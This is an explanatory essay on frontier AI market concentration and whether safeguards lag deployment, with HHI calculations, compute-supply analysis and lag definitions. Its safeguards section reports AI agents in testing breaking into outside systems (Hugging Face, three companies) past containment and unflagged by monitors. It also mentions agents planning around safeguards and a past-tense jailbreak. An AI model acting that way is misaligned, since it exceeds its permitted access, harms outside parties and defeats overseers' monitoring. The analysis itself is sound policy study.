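# Concentration in Frontier AI and Whether Safeguards Lag Deployment

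## What the claim says and what a lag in safeguards would be

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They write software, answer expert questions in science and law, and work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. Many researchers and legislators believe that protections against misuse and misbehaviour are added to the models too late, and that the delay comes from the small number of companies, who owns them and governments' limited power over them.

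Official bodies have made part of this claim in similar words. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up a year earlier, found that "safeguards are not advancing at the pace of capabilities". The finding, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), came after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Whether this gap in speed exists and whether having few firms and private owners causes it are separate questions, and each has to be defined in terms that can be checked against a record.

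### Developers and safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring model available to the public on 3 December 2026, by the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind are close. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the same score as an earlier Claude, Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models in the United States. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names the Chinese developers Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine developers on safety, including Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from China and Mistral from Europe.

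How many of these count as frontier depends on how far behind the best models they can be. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so a cut-off of 100 days would include Kimi but not Ergo. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case a ranking of public models understates some laboratory's lead.

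A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts technical safeguards by where they act. Some change the model itself. For example, a developer can remove hazardous virology papers from the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests. Others act around the model while it runs. These include filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that look for suspicious patterns of use, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep an agent from touching outside systems. Watermarks help people trace a model's output once it is in circulation. Developers also control access by checking who their customers are or by giving a model to a few trusted users first.

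These measures differ in when a developer can add them. A developer can add a filter to a hosted service at any time, but removing a subject from the training data after training means training the model again. Testing protects people only when someone acts on the results. Many developers link testing to action in a safety framework, a published set of rules for how the company will test models for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

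### What deployment means

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say this use can begin weeks or months before release. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

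Outsiders know little about this stage, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledges while trying to map it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that it matters even if every public model is safe, because companies use their strongest models to speed up their own research, so internal choices shape what the public gets later. The same paper notes that if a law regulates "deployment" but exempts "research", a system that does a company's daily work can pass for research.

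Commercial deployment means making a model available to paying customers or the public, usually through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer still runs the model and can change it or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, and no one can then recall the copies or stop a user from removing the safeguards.

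Moonshot went through both stages in twelve days. Willison records that the company began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro over its API on 23 October 2026, promising to publish the weights by 4 November, and published them that day. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model for every customer.

### The claim, step by step

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, packs most of the argument into its opening: a handful of powerful developers write their own standards, companies too often put the bottom line before safety, and the country has "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability". In numbered form the claim runs:

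1. A few companies build the frontier models.
2. Those companies answer to owners who gain from early release.
3. No public authority can make the companies wait.
4. So safeguards trail deployment.

The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Owners also lose when a product does harm, because customers leave and victims sue. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots, including suits against OpenAI and Google. For early release to be profitable, much of the harm has to fall on people who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets users create sexual images of real people without their consent, harming the victims psychologically and socially. They argue that companies have least reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed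 or hard to trace to a source. The premise about owners is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. It is stronger, for example, when a user abuses a stranger's photograph than when a business's data leaks, because the business can switch providers.

The premise about public authority is false if taken literally. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Neither case was a routine check that every model must pass, because the order to Anthropic came after release and OpenAI was answering a request. A more defensible premise would be that no authority has a settled legal power to review each frontier model before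 release and block it. According to the Commons committee, British ministers lack that power. In Washington, three bills would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

### Concentration or competition

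The claim starts with concentration as the cause, but its supporters usually describe competition as the mechanism, and a company without rivals would not face that pressure. Bengio and colleagues write that a firm which delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired their report, told diplomats in September 2026 that the developers admit to catastrophic risks and say they are "locked in a race" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

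The *International AI Safety Report* treats reliance on a few models as a danger because when many applications run on the same model, one fault spreads to all of them. This makes a failed safeguard more harmful, but it does not explain why the safeguard would be late. The remedies for the two problems also conflict, since more developers would spread the dependence across more models but add competitors to the race.

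Racing and concentration could both cause the lag, since a handful of firms can compete fiercely. Concentration might also contribute by letting the few companies that understand the models decide what everyone else learns about them. But the two explanations predict different things. If the race causes the lag, a developer with a long lead should take more time before release, and companies should find it easier to wait when their rivals wait too. If concentration causes it, the lag should shrink as customers gain safer alternatives.

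Companies' conduct gives some support to the idea of a race. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace because capabilities were outrunning safeguards, and other major developers backed the call, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. This evidence deserves less weight because it is convenient for a company to say that its rivals would not wait, whether or not that is the real reason.

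### Four senses of lag

"Safeguards lag deployment" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worth nothing for another.

| Sense | A lag exists when | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | People use the model before the safeguard exists | Dated records put first use ahead of the safeguard | The developer holds the model back until the safeguard works |
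| Coverage | The safeguard omits some uses | Risky uses go ahead with no equivalent protection | The omitted uses carry little of the risk, or another safeguard protects them |
| Strength | The safeguard is present but fails at its stated task | It fails more often than the developer said it would | Failures are rare, lie outside the task, or meet a second barrier |
| Pace | Capability grows faster than protection | The risk left over after safeguards rises from model to model | That risk holds steady or falls as capability rises |

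Order looks the simplest to check, because it needs only a named safeguard, a named use and their dates. Some lateness is unavoidable, because no developer can repair a weakness before somebody discovers it. For example, researchers found that people could get around models' refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A late repair counts heavily against a developer only if it knew, or could have known, of the danger when it released the model.

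The most telling recent cases of a lag in coverage come from inside the companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and misuse classifiers when they hacked three companies during testing. OpenAI described its safeguards as "intentionally not enabled" in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, the safeguards existed but did not cover the test runs. A developer can have a good reason to turn filters off in a test, since it wants to learn the worst the model can do. But containment is then the only protection, and in both cases the models reached real systems outside the test.

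Safeguards can also leave out some kinds of harm. Safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks give less attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. A developer may address those harms outside its framework, so a critic has to check its other measures before calling the use unprotected.

The Hugging Face break-in also concerns the strength of safeguards. Some monitoring was running, but by OpenAI's own account it failed to flag what the agents were doing. A single failure shows that a safeguard can fail, but calling the safeguard weak requires a failure rate and a standard to compare it with. It also requires looking at the layers of safeguards together. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in ten, and so does a separate monitor. One harmful request in a hundred gets past both if they fail independently,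 but the share rises towards one in ten if the same trick works on both.

Standards are scarcer. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. If a developer hasn't declared an acceptable failure rate, critics can treat every failure as proof of a lag, and the company can call each one an exception.

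The UN panel and the Commons committee meant lag in pace, which is the hardest sense to measure. Dates capture part of it. If people start using a model on date *d* and its safeguard starts working on date *s*, the lag in order is *L* = *s* − *d*, and safeguards are falling behind when *L* grows from one model to the next. But a developer could have every safeguard working on each release day and still fall behind, because a stronger model does more damage when a safeguard fails. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of harmful requests that get through from 10% to 5%, while the damage from each success triples. If each success originally did 1 unit of damage, expected damage per attempt rises by 50%, from 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

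Measurements exist for only part of that sum. Public indexes put the capability of models from different years on one scale. On protection, Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, so protection is improving in absolute terms. The claim about pace then depends on how much more harm a successful attack now does, and nobody has good data on that over time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that agents may come to understand a safeguard and plan around it, so a safeguard could grow weaker even if nobody changes it.

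### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model in January, and the company puts it on sale in March. An independent tester examines it in April, and in May the company adds a filter against misuse, such as requests for malware. The filter is four months late if the lag is counted from internal use, but two months late if it is counted from the sale. Critics and defenders of the company could therefore quote different figures, and both would be right.

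How to measure the lag depends on the harm. Customers can't misuse the model before March, so two months is the fairer figure for a filter aimed at them, unless the company also worries about misuse by its own staff. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, or a thief who copies the weights, is a danger from January. For those harms, the relevant dates are when the company began monitoring internal use and when it secured the weights, not when it added the misuse filter. The timing of the independent test matters because its results could have stopped the sale in February but can only prompt a repair in April.

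If the company had also published the weights in April, the May filter would protect only users of its own service, and the lag would continue indefinitely for every downloaded copy.

These dates don't show the other kinds of lag. The May filter might ignore requests in a little-used language, which would be a lag in coverage, or an attacker might get past it in June with a simple rewording, which would be a lag in strength. Measuring a lag in pace requires a second model. If the company starts selling the model's successor the following March and adds the matching filter in August, the delay between sale and filter has grown from two months to five.

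### Three traps in the evidence

First, the public learns of only some incidents. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's count of documented AI incidents, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and calls the evidence hard to dismiss. But the count depends on how many people use AI and how many journalists are looking for incidents, as well as on how often things go wrong. If use had doubled that year, incidents per user would have fallen by more than a fifth. The count can also be too low because companies can keep internal failures to themselves, and it doesn't record the harms that working filters prevent.

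Better reporting rules will help, but they will also make incident counts harder to compare over time. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), sets out how this could work. As more companies report, recorded incidents may rise even if the models behave no worse.

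A safeguard can be weak for reasons other than commercial pressure. Researchers cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended or explain why a model gives a particular answer, and pre-release tests are poor predictors of how models behave after release. A developer with no investors would face the same problems. Software that is given away can also lack safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's commentary on the report of the same name, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% (about eleven) had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools with high potential for misuse, 61.5% were fully open-source. But open-source tools can be commercial, and specialised biology tools are not frontier models, so the survey does not rule out the profit motive as a cause of weak safeguards. Better evidence would be a record of a release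 decision showing that a safeguard was ready or achievable and that managers released the model without it to meet a deadline.

The hardest problem is that nobody observes what a less commercial developer would have done with the same model. The Future of Life Institute's scores range from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic, on a scale with a maximum of 4.3, which suggests that commercial pressure leaves developers considerable room for choice. But all nine developers are companies or parts of companies, so the scores cannot show how a university or a state laboratory would have scored. Such a developer might have tested for longer, but it might also have had less money for monitoring or kept its failures secret.

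Governments that wait too long for the missing experiment leave people exposed, but making rules too early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The nearest substitutes for the experiment compare one company's release decisions before and after a rival's launch or a change in its ownership. Even then, the models and engineers' knowledge of how to protect them change between the two dates.

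## How concentrated frontier AI development is

The claim about safeguards rests on the premise that a few companies build the frontier models. How concentrated the field looks depends on whether one counts developers or countries. By one published measure, it is equivalent to about twenty equal-sized developers, but when another measure groups the same developers by country, it is equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries.

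### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the sum is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example, that number is 3.3, because the largest firm outweighs the smaller ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800; the 2010 threshold was 2,500 (Akimitsu, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A score of 1,800 corresponds to 5.6 equal firms, so any market with five or fewer firms is highly concentrated, however evenly they share it.

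A market concentration score can be high even when competition is strong, because customers may have moved to the best product. It can also be misleadingly low if the market is defined to include products that buyers would not accept as substitutes.

### Counting models, users or money

Akimitsu reports a developer index of around 490 for 2025, using a list of frontier models from the research group Epoch AI. When the study groups the models by their developers' nationality instead, the index is 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 models on the list for 2025.

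The 2026 score of 5,539 covers only 23 models, released up to July, and corresponds to a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. If two of the 16 had come from the second country, the score would have been 4,934. The 2025 counts are more reliable because they cover the full year, and the Chinese and American shares alone give about 4,040. So concentration by country has clearly risen since 2023, but the latest jump could shrink when the 2026 data are complete. The national index is also a poor measure of competition between companies, because two American developers can be close rivals.

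Counting models has a different weakness, because it gives every release the same weight whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose ten developers release one model each, and one of them earns 82% of the revenue while the others earn 2% each. The index is 1,000 by model count and 6,760 by revenue. A list of 164 models from one year must also include many well short of the best.

Usage is a better guide if the sample is good. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149 from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of OpenRouter usage and no other reached 16%. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's language-model use, according to research cited in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a review from the think tank Centre for European Policy. Its customers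 have also chosen a service built for switching between models, so they probably spread their use more widely than people who pay for a single chatbot.

Usage shares also don't reflect differences in price. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, and American developers' models handled about 33%. Research cited by Küsters and Kullas found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average in 2025. If the American models were all closed and that price gap still held, their third of the usage would account for about three-quarters of the spending.

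Nobody has published a full set of revenue shares, but the partial figures suggest more concentration than the model counts do. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude had 42% of the market for code generation and OpenAI had 21%, according to an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Those shares alone give an index of 2,205, so this segment was highly concentrated even if hundreds of small firms shared the rest. Anthropic's accounts, now public because it has sold shares on the stock market, show revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Calculating Anthropic's market share from that revenue would require matching figures for OpenAI and for Google's model business.

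Even with complete revenue figures, measured concentration depends on whether partners are counted as one company. At the end of 2023, OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, according to data used in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic analysis of the market for large AI models. Counting the three as separate companies gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and counting those two as one seller gives at least 4,810.

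Data on each developer's computing power are scarcer still. For capability, measured concentration depends on which developers count as frontier. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count, the index is at least 3,333, its value when three firms have equal shares. Adding Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by about three months, lowers that minimum to 2,500. Frontier AI is highly concentrated under any definition that includes five or fewer developers, whatever their market shares.

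### Entry and falling prices

The number of companies selling language models has grown quickly. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of such models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

The brief also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and most models stay on it for only a few months. A developer can reach it with a cheap, middling model if nothing at that price is better, so not all eight build models that are at the frontier of capability.

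Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD. Customers clearly gained, but cheaper technology, and not only competition, can lower prices. Küsters and Kullas cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs fall faster than prices, sellers keep more of each dollar. Customers' total bills may still rise because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

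Turnover among the leaders is better evidence of competition. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Küsters and Kullas called the market "winner-takes-most" in 2024, but in January 2026 they wrote that it had become much more competitive than they had expected. They added that the next generation of models may need so much capital that the market narrows again.

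### Chips and cloud

Every developer needs computing power, and its supply is much more concentrated. Training and running a large model takes thousands of AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic inside neural networks. Making an accelerator requires high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip data, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light print the processor's finest features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

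The scores below come from Akimitsu, except the accelerator score, which is the square of the leader's share and therefore a minimum. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Who leads | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases, by developer | Many developers | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | Largest provider, 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
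| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | Largest firm, about 86% | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

Nvidia leads the accelerator market. Küsters and Kullas put its share between 80% and 92%, depending on the segment. Software protects that position because researchers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a developer that changes chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Google's own chips, called TPUs, are the most credible alternative, and AMD's are another, but neither has yet ended Nvidia's dominance.

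The cloud market is less concentrated than its reputation suggests. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon had 30% of the global market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which keeps the Herfindahl-Hirschman index below the 1,800 threshold. The OECD gives the top three a larger combined share, 74%, but for 2023. Both figures cover all cloud services, so a developer looking for tens of thousands of the newest accelerators may have fewer suppliers to choose from than those shares imply.

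A concentrated supplier can affect a developer by raising its price or by refusing to supply it. A price rise matters roughly in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost, so if an input makes up half the cost, a 10% rise in its price raises the total by about 5%. Gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone, is a tiny share of a chip's cost, so the main danger for chipmakers is being cut off. Computing power is a much larger share of an AI developer's costs. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A 10% price rise would have added $560 million to that quarter's costs.

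### Why the market for models might narrow

Korinek and Vipra start from the cost of training, which a developer pays once, before the first sale. Serving each customer then costs much less. If training costs *F*, each unit of use costs *c* and the developer sells *q* units, its average cost per unit is *F*/*q* + *c*. Suppose *F* is $3 billion and *c* is $1. A developer that sells one billion units must charge $4 for each to break even, while one that sells three billion must charge only $2. At any price between $2 and $4, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses money.

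Training costs have also been rising. Computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a comparable training run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

Economies of scope add to the advantage. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and answer health questions, so a developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries. A rival that serves only one industry has to recover its full training cost from that industry, unless it can adapt someone else's model.

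User feedback may also help a leader, because users' conversations provide material for further training. Korinek and Vipra say this feedback matters for AI models as it does for digital platforms, although user data are not the main source of better models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that feedback can favour the laggard when extra data soon stop helping. Other network effects are weaker than on platforms, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins. Still, people tend to stay with the product they know.

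Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop specific to AI, in which a laboratory's best internal model speeds up its work on the next one. The leader then improves faster than its rivals, so its lead grows with each generation. This happens only if the speed-up from better tools outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

These forces could lead to market tipping, in which one firm or a small group pulls so far ahead that the others give up. Digital platforms went through this in the 2000s. Many firms entered and lost money for years in the hope of winning the market, the losses became unsustainable, and the survivors then earned high profits. Fierce competition and low prices can therefore come before a monopoly, which makes the OECD's figures less reassuring.

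Vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production such as chips, data centres, models and office software, can also lead to concentration. Google has all four. An integrated company could deny rivals computing power or build its own model into products that billions of people already use. Customers can also benefit, because an integrated company avoids adding a separate profit margin at each stage. The harm depends on whether rivals have alternatives, and they have more alternatives for models than for chips.

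### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second network would double the cost without adding much water. In AI, the argument goes, rival firms waste money by training near-identical models, and rising costs will leave room for fewer firms.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers the market can support only if they grow faster than revenue net of the cost of serving customers. As a rough illustration, if that net revenue totals $60 billion in a year and each developer must spend $10 billion on training, at most six developers can cover their costs. If training costs triple and net revenue stays the same, the limit falls to two, but if both triple, it remains six. Korinek and Vipra describe a growing push towards natural monopoly and say it is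 unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Demand has been growing. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The theory also fits AI less well than it fits water. A water company with spare room in its pipes can serve an extra customer cheaply, but a leading AI developer can't if it has run out of chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

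The products also differ. Küsters and Kullas describe Claude as strong in coding, and Gemini as strong in handling long documents and combining text with images. A customer who needs both models' strengths may pay two developers, so training two models is not entirely wasteful.

A training run also loses its value much faster than a pipe. If a model leads for only a few months, the developer must soon pay for another training run, and a newcomer can enter at that point without matching the leader's past spending. Newcomers can also save money by learning from published methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the base of its R1 model, which competed with GPT-4. Such estimates usually leave out failed and trial runs, so the full development cost was higher.

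Rapid turnover helps rich newcomers much more than poor ones, though, because every developer has to keep spending to compete. So far the evidence fits an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, whose members have not been able to keep newcomers out. The strongest argument for expecting a monopoly is the research loop. If it were producing one, a single developer's lead would widen over several generations of models, but from 2023 to early 2026 the leaders' advantage over other developers shrank.

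### What it costs to compete at the top

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to an EconoTimes report on an amendment dated 10 November 2026. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

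The total has grown fast. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported $518 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel. The October prospectus gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. The totals may not cover the same contracts, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of new spending.

The $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the first year is slightly more than the $68 billion it would make in annual sales at its third-quarter rate. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover about fourteen months of the commitments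 at the first year's pace.

Anthropic owes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the cloud capacity unused (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected.

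These sums are not strictly the cost of entry. They cover computing for customers as well as for training, run for almost two decades, and come from contracts signed by a company that already has billions in sales. An entrant could start smaller and add capacity as its sales grew. Economists also distinguish large costs from sunk costs, which a failed entrant cannot recover. A newcomer that buys chips can sell them or rent them out, but one bound by a minimum-payment contract may still have to pay.

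A few million dollars could buy DeepSeek a training run that produced a model almost as good as an older one, but staying at the top and competing with Anthropic for its largest customers still takes access to tens of billions of dollars a year. Few companies have that much without a rich parent company or the stock market.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested significantly in Anthropic. They also supply its computing power, sell competing AI products and buy its models, as Forlini notes. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the three could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders.

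Several AI developers have investors that are also their suppliers or competitors. By late 2024, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia, which sells chips to all the leading developers, had invested too. Korinek and Vipra also list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in France's Mistral. In China, Moonshot's backers included Tencent and Alibaba, which builds its own models.

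An ordinary HHI calculation treats each firm as independent, so it misses the financial ties between them. Microsoft gains when either OpenAI or Anthropic does well, which gives it less reason to help one take business from the other. It is harder to establish how much influence a stake brings. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft had not gained de facto control. The US Federal Trade Commission also examined the partnership, including whether Microsoft had scaled back its own AI research after partnering with OpenAI.

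A cloud company can also finance a developer that then spends the money on the company's cloud. Forlini puts Google's potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure in 2026 at $20 billion, while Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google come to six times that amount over the life of the contract. This arrangement lets a young developer obtain computing power that it could not pay for in advance, but it also means the developers best placed to grow are those that a large supplier has chosen to finance.

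Anthropic has tried to limit this dependence. It runs its models on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, using software that moves work between them. Between May and October 2026 it agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, a rival developer. It has also begun leasing data centres directly, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to deprive Anthropic of computing, though a smaller developer would struggle to get the same terms.

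### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, because anyone with enough hardware can run them without paying a developer for each use. How much they limit prices depends on how far they trail the leading models. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind on general benchmarks, but the gap is larger in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

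With a lag of three months, a customer who waits that long can download a model that matches today's best general performance, but many customers don't wait. In research cited by Küsters and Kullas, closed models had 80% of usage on OpenRouter in 2025 despite costing six times as much, and some customers chose them even when an open model was both cheaper and better. The difficulty of switching, trust in a brand and lack of information could all explain that. Chinese open-weight models had a 66% share on the same platform in July 2026, which suggests that such habits can change within about a year, at least among programmers who compare prices.

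Open weights don't ease the chip shortage. A company that downloads Kimi still has to rent or buy accelerators to run it, probably from the same few suppliers. Models that developers keep private or offer only to selected customers may also be further ahead of open ones.

### Where the concentration lies

The markets for accelerators, memory, packaging and chip-printing machines are concentrated by any reasonable measure, and no developer can avoid the main suppliers for long. Cloud computing falls below the official threshold for concentration, but the three largest providers have more influence than their market shares suggest because they also own stakes in the developers they supply. The market for applications built on cheaper or open-weight models is competitive, with dozens of developers and falling prices.

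The market for the most capable models is concentrated but competitive. Three or four developers lead it, which puts it above the 1,800 line however they divide the sales, and the money needed to join them keeps rising. The premise that a few companies build the frontier models is therefore sound. Yet none of them has held a secure lead. A rival's model can overtake a new release within months, so a leading developer has little time to benefit from its position and large bills to pay in the meantime.

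## Whether fewer developers means better or worse safeguards

A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months gives up a lot by spending one of those months on testing. With fewer rivals, it would lose less by waiting. But its customers would have fewer alternatives if it cut corners, and market power does not make a company pay for harm to third parties. Having fewer developers can therefore strengthen or weaken safeguards, depending largely on who bears the losses when a model fails.

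### The case for fewer developers

The argument that fewer developers would be safer has four premises:

1. Testing delays a release, and rivals win customers during the delay.
2. Every extra rival makes it more likely that at least one won't wait.
3. A few developers can agree to wait, and check on one another, more easily than many can.
4. A developer with a large share of the market keeps more of the benefit of its own safety work.

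The first premise holds only where customers switch in large numbers to the newest or most capable model. The second follows mostly from arithmetic. If each developer has a 10% chance of skipping a vital test, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one skips it is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. That increase matters most for harms that a single careless release can cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For ordinary errors, the damage depends more on how many people use the careless developer's model.

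The fourth premise draws on *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of a company that insures AI. Safety research has large fixed costs, and rivals can copy the results. If one of ten equal developers pays for a new technique, it may get only a tenth of the benefit. Developers also share reputational damage. An AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, which damaged the whole American nuclear industry, would hurt careful developers along with the careless one, so each has too little reason to prevent it.

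Belfield (2024) takes this reasoning furthest in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in one joint public-private project. Belfield argues that this could be safer and less adversarial than rival projects led by companies or single states. But governments would help run the project, so its success would be weak evidence for a private monopoly. The plan also depends on training staying too expensive for almost anyone else.

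### The case for more developers

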